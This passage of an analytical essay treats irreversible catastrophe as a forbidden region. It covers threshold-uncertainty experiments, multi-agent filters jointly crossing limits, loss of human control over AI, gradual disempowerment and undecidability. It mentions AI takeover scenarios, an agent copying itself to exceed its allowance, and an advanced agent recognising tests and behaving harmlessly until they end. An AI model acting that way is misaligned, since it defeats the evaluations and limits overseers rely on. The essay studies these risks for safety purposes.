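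If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, no chip is clearly the last one needed. Each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the giver. The giver also receives €0.05 from the pool, so a €1 chip returns €0.20 to the giver and €2 to the group. The group should therefore buy every chip, but each member does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others.

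Suppose all ten members have agreed to give 20 chips each, which would leave each with €10. A member who gives only the ten cheap chips would get €18 on average, allowing for the 10 percent chance of loss this creates. But if everyone does the same, the pool holds only 100 chips, the loss is certain and each member ends up with nothing.

Barrett writes that when the threshold is known, "nature herself enforces" the agreement, because a country that does too little brings the catastrophe on itself. When the threshold is uncertain, doing a little less only makes catastrophe a little more likely, so the threat enforces the agreement less strongly. Carlsson and colleagues give the same explanation in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, that under uncertainty each person can change the chance of success only slightly.

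The calculation also shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. With a loss of $X$, an expensive chip that costs $c$ and a return of $b$ from the pool, a member has reason to buy the chip only if

$$\frac{X}{w}+b\ge c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w\le\frac{X}{c-b},$$

where $w$ is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. With these payoffs, the limit is $15/0.95$, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with three narrower ranges. The first and last rows of the table reuse the 2012 results.

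| Possible thresholds | Return on one more €1 chip | Chips needed for certain safety | Average number of chips in the pool | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

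The big drop came between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. In the second row, the other six groups still had some chance of avoiding the loss. In the third, the loss was certain for all ten groups, although the range was only five chips wider at each end. The theory predicted the amounts less well. It implies that nobody should give anything once the range is too wide, but the students kept giving, mostly because the first ten chips were cheap.

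### Later experiments

The students in these studies decided only once, whereas countries and companies can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). Each person started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round to the group's total. If that total fell short of the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of what they had left.

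When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90 percent reached it. When the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 percent reached $120, its average value. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, as 40 percent reached $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70 percent did, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement over no warning could be due to chance. Even then, only 20 percent of groups reached $132, which would have made them completely safe and cost each person $22.

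Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then ran a larger version online, with 750 people in groups of five. Two of its results limit the earlier conclusion. When the threshold was fairly low, uncertainty did not reduce contributions, perhaps because the range was narrower than in previous repeated games. When the threshold was high, many groups missed it even though they knew where it was. Only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150 tokens, which required three-quarters of the group's tokens. When groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150.

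Other groups in that experiment learned halfway through that the threshold was around 150 tokens instead of around 100. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28 to 36 percent reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. The rules let a group contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds, so any group with fewer than 50 in the pool when the warning came had already left the cooperative kernel for a threshold of 150. It had done so without breaking any rule or missing any target it knew of.

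Angioloni and Cerroni (2024), in *Farmers' cooperation to improve water quality under scientific uncertainty*, adapted the 2012 game for 140 livestock farmers in Northern Ireland, who decided how much lakeside land to fence off from their animals. Uncertainty about the loss did some harm, but uncertainty about the threshold again did more. However, each farmer played alone, with payoffs that depended on choices other farmers had made earlier. The uncertainty also fell from round to round in a fixed order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Angioloni and Cerroni also describe an experiment with 256 Colombian fishers in which an uncertain threshold did not increase overuse.

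None of these games shows how governments or companies would behave when the stakes are enormous and the players unequal. But the argument about incentives applies beyond students playing for small sums, to any case where one party bears the burden of holding back and everyone shares the benefit. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that do not join.

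### The last safe step

Giving each agent a safety filter doesn't solve this problem. The filter makes an agent obey its rule whatever its incentives are, but if the rule only forbids each agent to cross the threshold on its own, the agents can still cross it together.

Suppose a lake can take 100 units of a pollutant before harm becomes unavoidable, and already holds 90. Ten agents each have a task that would add 2 units. Each agent's filter blocks any action that would take the total above 100. All ten check the lake at the same moment, calculate that their own action would bring it to 92, and go ahead. The lake ends up at 110. Every filter worked as designed, because no agent's action would have taken the total above 100 by itself.

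Examining the outcome afterward doesn't identify a responsible agent either. If any one agent had done nothing, the total would still have been 108. The gridworld penalties from an earlier section compare an action with doing nothing, so no agent would incur one for the lost lake. One agent's choice doesn't change the result, since the lake is lost if the comparison assumes that the other nine act and safe if it assumes that they don't.

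The outcome depends on what each filter assumes about the other agents.

| Assumption or arrangement | Result of each check | Agents that act | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others add nothing | 90 + 2 = 92, allowed | 10 | 110 |
| The others add 2 each | 90 + 18 + 2 = 110, blocked | none | 90 |
| Agents act in turn and see the latest total | allowed until the total is 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Each agent may add at most 1 unit | 2 is too much, 1 is allowed | 10, at half size | 100 |

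The first two assumptions are false once every agent adopts them. If they all assume the others will hold back, none of them does. If they all assume the worst, they stay safe but leave 10 units of harmless capacity unused. Acting in turn works because each agent sees what the earlier ones have done, but it gives the whole margin to whoever acts first and leaves none for accidents.

The last row divides the margin. If the threshold is $\theta$, the present level is $s$ and agent $i$ may add at most $a_i$, the group is safe as long as

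$$a_1+a_2+\dots+a_n\le\theta-s.$$

Such allowances limit what the other agents may do. An agent can then have a guarantee that holds against everything the others are allowed to do, whereas a guarantee against all possible behaviour would have left it no room to act. The shares need not be equal, and an agent that doesn't need its share could give it to another. Risk tolerances must also be divided, because small risks add up across agents as they do over time.

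The guarantee holds only if $n$ is right and every agent keeps to its share. If one agent starts a copy of itself and the copy also has an allowance of 1 unit, eleven permitted actions bring the lake to 101. The students' problem returns when the threshold is uncertain. If $\theta$ could be anywhere between 95 and 105, each agent can take only half a unit if the lake is to be completely safe. An agent that takes a whole unit gets all the benefit of the extra half unit, but it creates a 5 percent chance of losing the lake, a risk that all ten share.

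A single filter at the lake could count every addition as it arrives and stop the one that would cross the threshold, without predicting what anyone will do. All the agents would have to act through that filter, as they might if they all worked on one company's database. Agents with different owners have no such filter unless the owners agree to build one.

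## Permanent loss of human control over AI

People who worry about an irreversible AI catastrophe usually mean that humanity permanently loses control over AI systems or over its own future. Nobody has specified the region of states from which people can no longer prevent this loss. One obstacle is the word "control", which much of the literature leaves undefined, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026).

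They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a set of states of the world that someone wants, so control closely resembles a capture basin. The goals within people's reach in a state $x$ are

$$\mathcal{G}(x)=\{C : x\in\mathrm{Capt}_{\text{people}}(C)\},$$

where the subscript means that only people's actions count. People lose control when this collection shrinks, and lose it permanently when no policy leads back to a state where the collection is large. No AI system has to gain control for this to happen. If one disrupted the food supply badly enough, people could no longer reliably feed themselves, although nobody else would be in charge of the food either.

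The formula leaves out the word "reliably", which would require a probability. It also assumes that people can choose a goal. A parliament that can't agree on anything has lost control even if it could physically reach every goal. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative, since a company's managers may keep it while its customers lose it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low human influence from permanent loss of influence. People might stay numerous and prosperous while losing their influence over where civilisation is heading. Anyone who considers such influence essential would place that world in the failure set. It would be in the unrecoverable region only if people had also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. The paper writes human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, with no threshold or calibrated scale.

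### Existential catastrophe as a region

Philosophers have worked longer on a broader term, existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures.

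Both definitions describe leaving a capture basin. Let $C$ be the set of states in which humanity, or whatever succeeds it, has realised much of its potential. An existential catastrophe takes the world out of $\mathrm{Capt}(C)$, the set of states from which some policy leads to $C$. The unrecoverable region is defined similarly, but its target is the viability kernel rather than a good future.

The kernel itself would be a poor fit. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If a state is acceptable only while humanity exists, no policy keeps the world acceptable forever, so the kernel is empty. The word "premature" in Bostrom's definition avoids this problem.

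Bostrom also thinks that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory toward a destination, instead of a sustainable state that it can stay in, because it is like a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for years or drift through space for a very long time, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. Burning less fuel would only let it hover a little longer before it crashed, so it should burn more and get into space. The lake dilemma from the climate section poses a similar choice.

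Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, each defined in terms of technological maturity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that give humanity close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

| Class | What happens | In terms of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | humanity dies out before maturity | a failure that no path leaves |
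| Permanent stagnation | humanity survives but never reaches maturity | perhaps acceptable for ages, but outside the capture basin; an eddy if civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering |
| Flawed realisation | humanity reaches maturity in an irremediably bad way | outside the target, whatever the technology; an abyss if things start well but are bound to decay |
| Subsequent ruination | humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | a path that leaves the basin after a good start |

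Bostrom notes that the first two classes require only a description of what happens, while the other two require a value judgement. If AI ran the world and people lived comfortably but decided nothing, one person could consider that a flawed realisation and another a success. These two people would disagree about which region the AI must never enter, even if they agreed on every fact and forecast.

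### An escape hatch that nobody uses

Greaves raises two objections that apply directly to capture basins. First, if a totalitarian regime took over the world and had a 1 percent chance of ever being overthrown, most people would call this an existential catastrophe, even though a good future would still be possible. Second, hardly anything ever becomes impossible in the literal sense, since even an extinct humanity could in principle reappear through a quantum fluctuation.

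Requiring a minimum probability solves this part of the problem. If the basin contains only states from which some policy has at least a 5 percent chance of reaching the target, the world under the regime is outside the basin, though it would still be inside if the minimum were 0.5 percent.

The other objection, that a capture basin assumes the best possible policy, is harder to answer. Imagined regimes show the problem. If everyone stopped work on the same day, people would almost certainly topple the regime, but nearly all of them keep working out of fear. The basin still includes this world, because the best policy would almost certainly succeed. Greaves argues that many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy. The cooperative kernel in the previous section has the same weakness.

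Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by a large fraction of the amount that immediate extinction would. Suppose the future is worth 100 on average without the regime, 5 under it and 0 after extinction, and there is a 1 percent chance of an overthrow that would restore the full 100. The regime's arrival then lowers the expected value to $0.99\times5+0.01\times100$, or about 6. This loss is 94 percent of the loss from extinction, so the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe if the required fraction is nine-tenths.

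This definition attaches a loss to each event instead of marking out states that an agent could avoid. It also counts some disasters that end. In one of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, and after the year 2200 everything returns to normal. The expected loss could match that of extinction, although the world could still reach as good a future as before. A forbidden region would cover this case only if the state included a record of the suffering, as with the drowned passenger in the first section.

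### The date that matters

In the short essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people should plan around when they will lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover. That could happen years before an AI holds political power, which is the event they try to predict.

One of his examples is a superhuman AI that is still confined. Nobody knows how to make it safe, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them to stop. In a second, weaker AIs are spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In a third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

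Kokotajlo's date is the moment when the path enters the unviable region, from which catastrophe can no longer be avoided. A rule that only forbids an AI to seize power would still allow the path to enter that region before any seizure occurs.

The translation is imperfect, because Kokotajlo defines the date for the people who work on reducing AI risk. A government that could close data centres might still be able to act after researchers who can only publish warnings have run out of options. In the example of the confined AI, the world may even be inside the cooperative kernel, since the developers could all agree to wait.

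People can also lose influence without being doomed. A passenger locked in a cabin has no influence over the boat, but if the crew is steering it safely home, the passenger has passed Kokotajlo's point without entering the unviable region. Influence comes in degrees. Suppose the best policy available this year could lower the risk of catastrophe from 60 to 20 percent, the best next year could lower it to 40 percent, and the best the year after to 58 percent. The date of Kokotajlo's point then depends on which reduction counts as significant. Kokotajlo acknowledges that control might be lost gradually over several years and that the process may already have begun.

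### A sudden loss or a slow one

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment worsen one another.

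When the accumulative path enters the unviable region depends on how strictly one reads "can avoid". If society only has to be able to carry on without further shocks, a weakened society could still do so, and it enters the region when the shock hits. If society must be able to withstand every plausible shock, it left the kernel earlier, during the erosion. The boat's move from 4 to 3 was ambiguous in the same way once gusts were possible. Kasirzadeh expects such a process to have critical thresholds but leaves their values for other work to determine.

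*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of human control that may happen without a final shock. People steer economies and states explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need their work. Wages are equal to about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending to about 70 percent. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied, much as governments funded mainly by oil revenue do now.

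People could permanently lose control over AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Attempts to protect one area can weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people depend on the state more than it depends on them. Every AI system involved may do exactly what its user asked, so filters on individual agents would not prevent the loss of control, just as ten filters did not save the shared lake.

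The process is hard to reverse because it also removes the means of reversing it. For example, a strike works only while the employer needs workers. People may keep the right to strike long after strikes stop working, so we could not detect the change by checking their formal rights. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" but do not say at what point it becomes so, and they list the thresholds as an open research question.

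Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides into catastrophe with little opposition, whereas history is full of resistance, conflict and reversals. In terms of kernels, the objection is that the accounts leave out many actions open to people, which makes the safe region look too small.

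This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail, including surveillance that lets a state stop protests before they grow. The disagreement is largely about timing. Opposition can change the outcome if it comes while votes, boycotts and strikes still have force. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely to arise at some point, but offers the historical comparisons as a guide to what might happen, so the comparisons can't settle whether it would come early enough.

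### Reversible steps and an irreversible sequence

Even a gradual loss of control has a region to forbid if it is irreversible, because it must contain at least one step that nobody can undo at the point where it occurs. If people could undo every step from the state it leads to, they could undo the whole sequence by working backwards. The irreversible step may consist only of waiting, as when the 48 hours for recovering a deleted database run out.

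Suppose ten hospitals hand diagnosis over to AI, one after another. A hospital that regrets the decision can borrow doctors from one that still diagnoses without AI to train its staff. The tenth decision is the first that can't be reversed, because nobody is left to do the training. The decision looks the same to each hospital. The boundary of the forbidden region can be drawn only if the state records how many hospitals still diagnose without AI, and the tenth hospital may not have that number.

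Even this boundary can be unclear if each reversal has a small chance of failing, because the risk adds up over many steps, as it did with the gusts on the river. No single step stands out as the one that makes the loss of control permanent, and the edge of the region depends on the minimum probability of regaining control that people require.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a simple model of such a process. It tracks human skill $H$ and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, $D$, both between 0 and 1:

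$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=D(1-D)\big[\gamma(K-H)+\delta D\big].$$

In the model, people learn at a rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they do themselves and forget at a rate $\beta$ as they delegate. They delegate more when the AI's ability $K$ exceeds their own and when others delegate too. As long as $K$ is below 1, people can settle into either keeping all their skill and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and having no skill left.

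The boundary between the starting points that lead to each outcome passes through a balance point, where skill and delegation stay constant. With equal rates of learning and forgetting and no social pressure ($\delta=0$), that point is at a skill of 0.8 and 17 percent delegation when $K$ is 0.8, and at a skill of 0.9 and 9 percent delegation when $K$ is 0.9. A society could therefore end up on the wrong side of the boundary because AI improved, even if it delegated no more than before. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a similar point in words, with a "reversibility threshold" that moves with the growth of AI and the depth of delegation.

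Park and colleagues call the loss of skill practically irreversible, but their equations only partly support this. If people stopped delegating altogether, skill would climb from zero to one half in about $4.6/\alpha$, less than a twentieth of the timescale they give for recovery. Skill stays at zero in the model because people keep delegating and the model gives them no way to decide otherwise. The boundary therefore belongs to a basin of attraction under one fixed pattern of behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people could still choose to stop, which the model does not address.

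The evidence behind the numbers is also thin. The researchers fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, including aviation and endoscopy, to a single measured decline, which they concede can't test the model. Their simulations show skill falling sharply near $K=0.85$. They estimate $K$ from exam and benchmark scores, and by that estimate GPT-4 had already passed this level in March 2023. Being able to read a scan unaided is also very different from having a say in how society is run. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone.

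### Lines that people have drawn

Governments and companies have to act before anyone has mapped the region, so they have set limits on things that are easier to observe. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The campaign's examples include bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that people cannot shut down.

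Several developers have written thresholds into their safety policies. Chin and colleagues report that Meta, under its policy, watches for abilities that could enable a loss of control, such as doing AI research autonomously or detecting monitoring. xAI measures tendencies such as deception. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

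| Line | What it limits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | an action | harm by a route that is not on the list |
| No system that people cannot shut down | a state | a working switch that nobody dares to use |
| Developers' thresholds | a capability | tests that miss the capability |
| $10^{25}$ operations in training | a stand-in for capability | ability gained after training |
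| Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 | a forecast | a wrong forecast |

Limiting an AI system's capability makes sense even if no one has mapped the safe states, because it enlarges the set of states that are safe whatever the system does. In the river example, the guaranteed kernel was likewise larger when the rival was weaker. Such a limit requires measuring capability, however, and Osogami (2025) warns in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that an advanced agent might recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over.

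Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

Kokotajlo's argument favours such a line, since a threshold that takes effect only after harm has become unavoidable protects nobody. But the announcement is a forecast of where the path is heading and doesn't locate the present state, and the company that made it also decides how to respond. Crossing such a threshold calls for stronger safeguards, so it is more like an early warning than the edge of the kernel.

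### Limits on sequences and on authority

Osogami proposes regulating how long an agent may act on its own. Nobody can define or fully observe the states of an open-ended environment, but a developer knows which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record those it has taken. Osogami considers single actions harmless under normal conditions, because developers can spot and remove the dangerous ones. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe, so Osogami argues that regulators should forbid such sequences.

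The permitted length of an action sequence would grow with experience. If people know that every sequence of up to $T-1$ actions has very low risk, they may treat sequences of $T$ actions as low-risk and allow them. Allowing $T+1$ actions would then require new evidence that sequences of $T$ actions have very low risk, not just low risk. To be 95 percent confident that the risk per sequence is below one in a million, regulators would need about three million representative runs without a catastrophe.

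PocketOS lost its database to a single legitimate command aimed at the wrong volume. The danger of an action or a sequence of actions depends on the state in which it starts, but Osogami hopes to avoid needing information about that state. An agent can also pass its work to a second agent, whose count starts at zero unless the rule covers both agents together. The proposal is better suited to a sudden loss of control than to a gradual one, because gradual disempowerment could proceed through millions of short tasks, each of which a person approved.

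A related proposal would limit authority instead. No single AI system could make an irreversible decision, command physical resources or expand itself without outside approval. This proposal does not rely on the system being right, because even a system that rarely makes mistakes can cause a disaster if it makes enough decisions. But people would have to identify irreversible decisions in advance, and the deleted database showed how hard that can be. The approval requirement would also not cover any decision that becomes irreversible only in combination with others, such as the tenth hospital's.

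### New actions and new kinds of state

Every method so far starts from a list of states and actions. An open-ended agent can write a new tool, start copies of itself or invent a technology, and each of these adds states or actions that were not on the list. A forbidden region defined from that list may therefore be out of date as soon as the agent does any of these things.

The effect depends on who gets the new action. If people gain a way to repair some harm, more states become recoverable, and the old map is merely too cautious. If an adversary gains an action, states marked safe on the map may no longer be safe. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. Nuclear weapons could have been like this, but they need fissile material that is rare and expensive.

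A different problem is that people may not have decided whether new kinds of state are acceptable. A map of states drawn in 1990 would not have included one in which some people's closest companion is a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that are hard to recognise in advance, and Bostrom suspects that our present ideas of what is valuable may be confused.

One reply is to treat everything off the map as forbidden until someone has examined it, as the learners with mentors did. This keeps the agent safe but removes most of what makes it open-ended. Another reply is to keep the map up to date by requiring review before an agent can acquire a tool, a permission or a copy of itself. People can then extend the map before the new action becomes available. This works for a company's software, but less well for an agent whose output is ideas, since nobody can review the consequences of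 an idea before someone has had it.

Bostrom suggests a third approach, which is to keep options open. If people don't know what they will value, they can at least protect their ability to find out and to steer accordingly. The acceptable set then consists of the states in which people can notice what is happening, decide what to do about it and act effectively, with no need for a list of harms. Chin and colleagues consider these three functions necessary for a working control loop. Somebody still has to measure them, however. A government could rehearse running the power grid without AI, for example, and count how many regions manage it. No comparable exercise would show whether voters could still change their minds about AI if AI systems supplied most of what they read.

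### What no procedure can decide

Even a complete list of states and actions would face a further objection. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applied the result to AI safety.

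Their argument starts with any program $P$ and input $I$, and constructs a new program that first runs $P$ on $I$ and then does something harmful. Assuming that $P$ itself is harmless, the new program causes harm if and only if $P$ stops. A perfect harm detector could therefore be used to determine whether $P$ stops, which no procedure can do for all programs, so no such detector exists. If a state includes a program and its memory, no general method can sort all such states into viable and unviable ones.

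The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so repeated deletion would always finish. But this is of no practical use, because the number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory has more than two billion digits. Running the program and watching it does not help either, because this would reveal harm only after it had occurred, and a program that had done nothing wrong so far might still do so later.

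A filter can approve only the programs it has proved safe and block the rest, so it does not have to determine whether every program is safe. It will block some harmless programs, but Turing's result does not rule out a filter whose approvals are all correct. Engineers can write their programs so that a proof is easy to find.

Gabriel Melo and colleagues developed this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment. They argue that developers should instead build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, which can still produce infinitely many different models. They also require every model to reach a final state within a finite number of steps. Developers then don't have to test a finished model for alignment, because its alignment follows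 from how it was built.

This answers the objection logically, but the developer must still state what "aligned" means in a form that a proof can use, which amounts to supplying the failure set. The property must also survive when operations are combined. Safety did not survive this at the shared lake, where the agents' actions were safe individually but unsafe together.

A program's effects can continue after it stops. A developer may prove that a model will write a hundred words and then halt, but if those words contain code and a reader runs it, the proof does not cover what happens next. To extend the proof, the developer would have to model the reader and every computer the reader can use, and those computers can run arbitrary programs.
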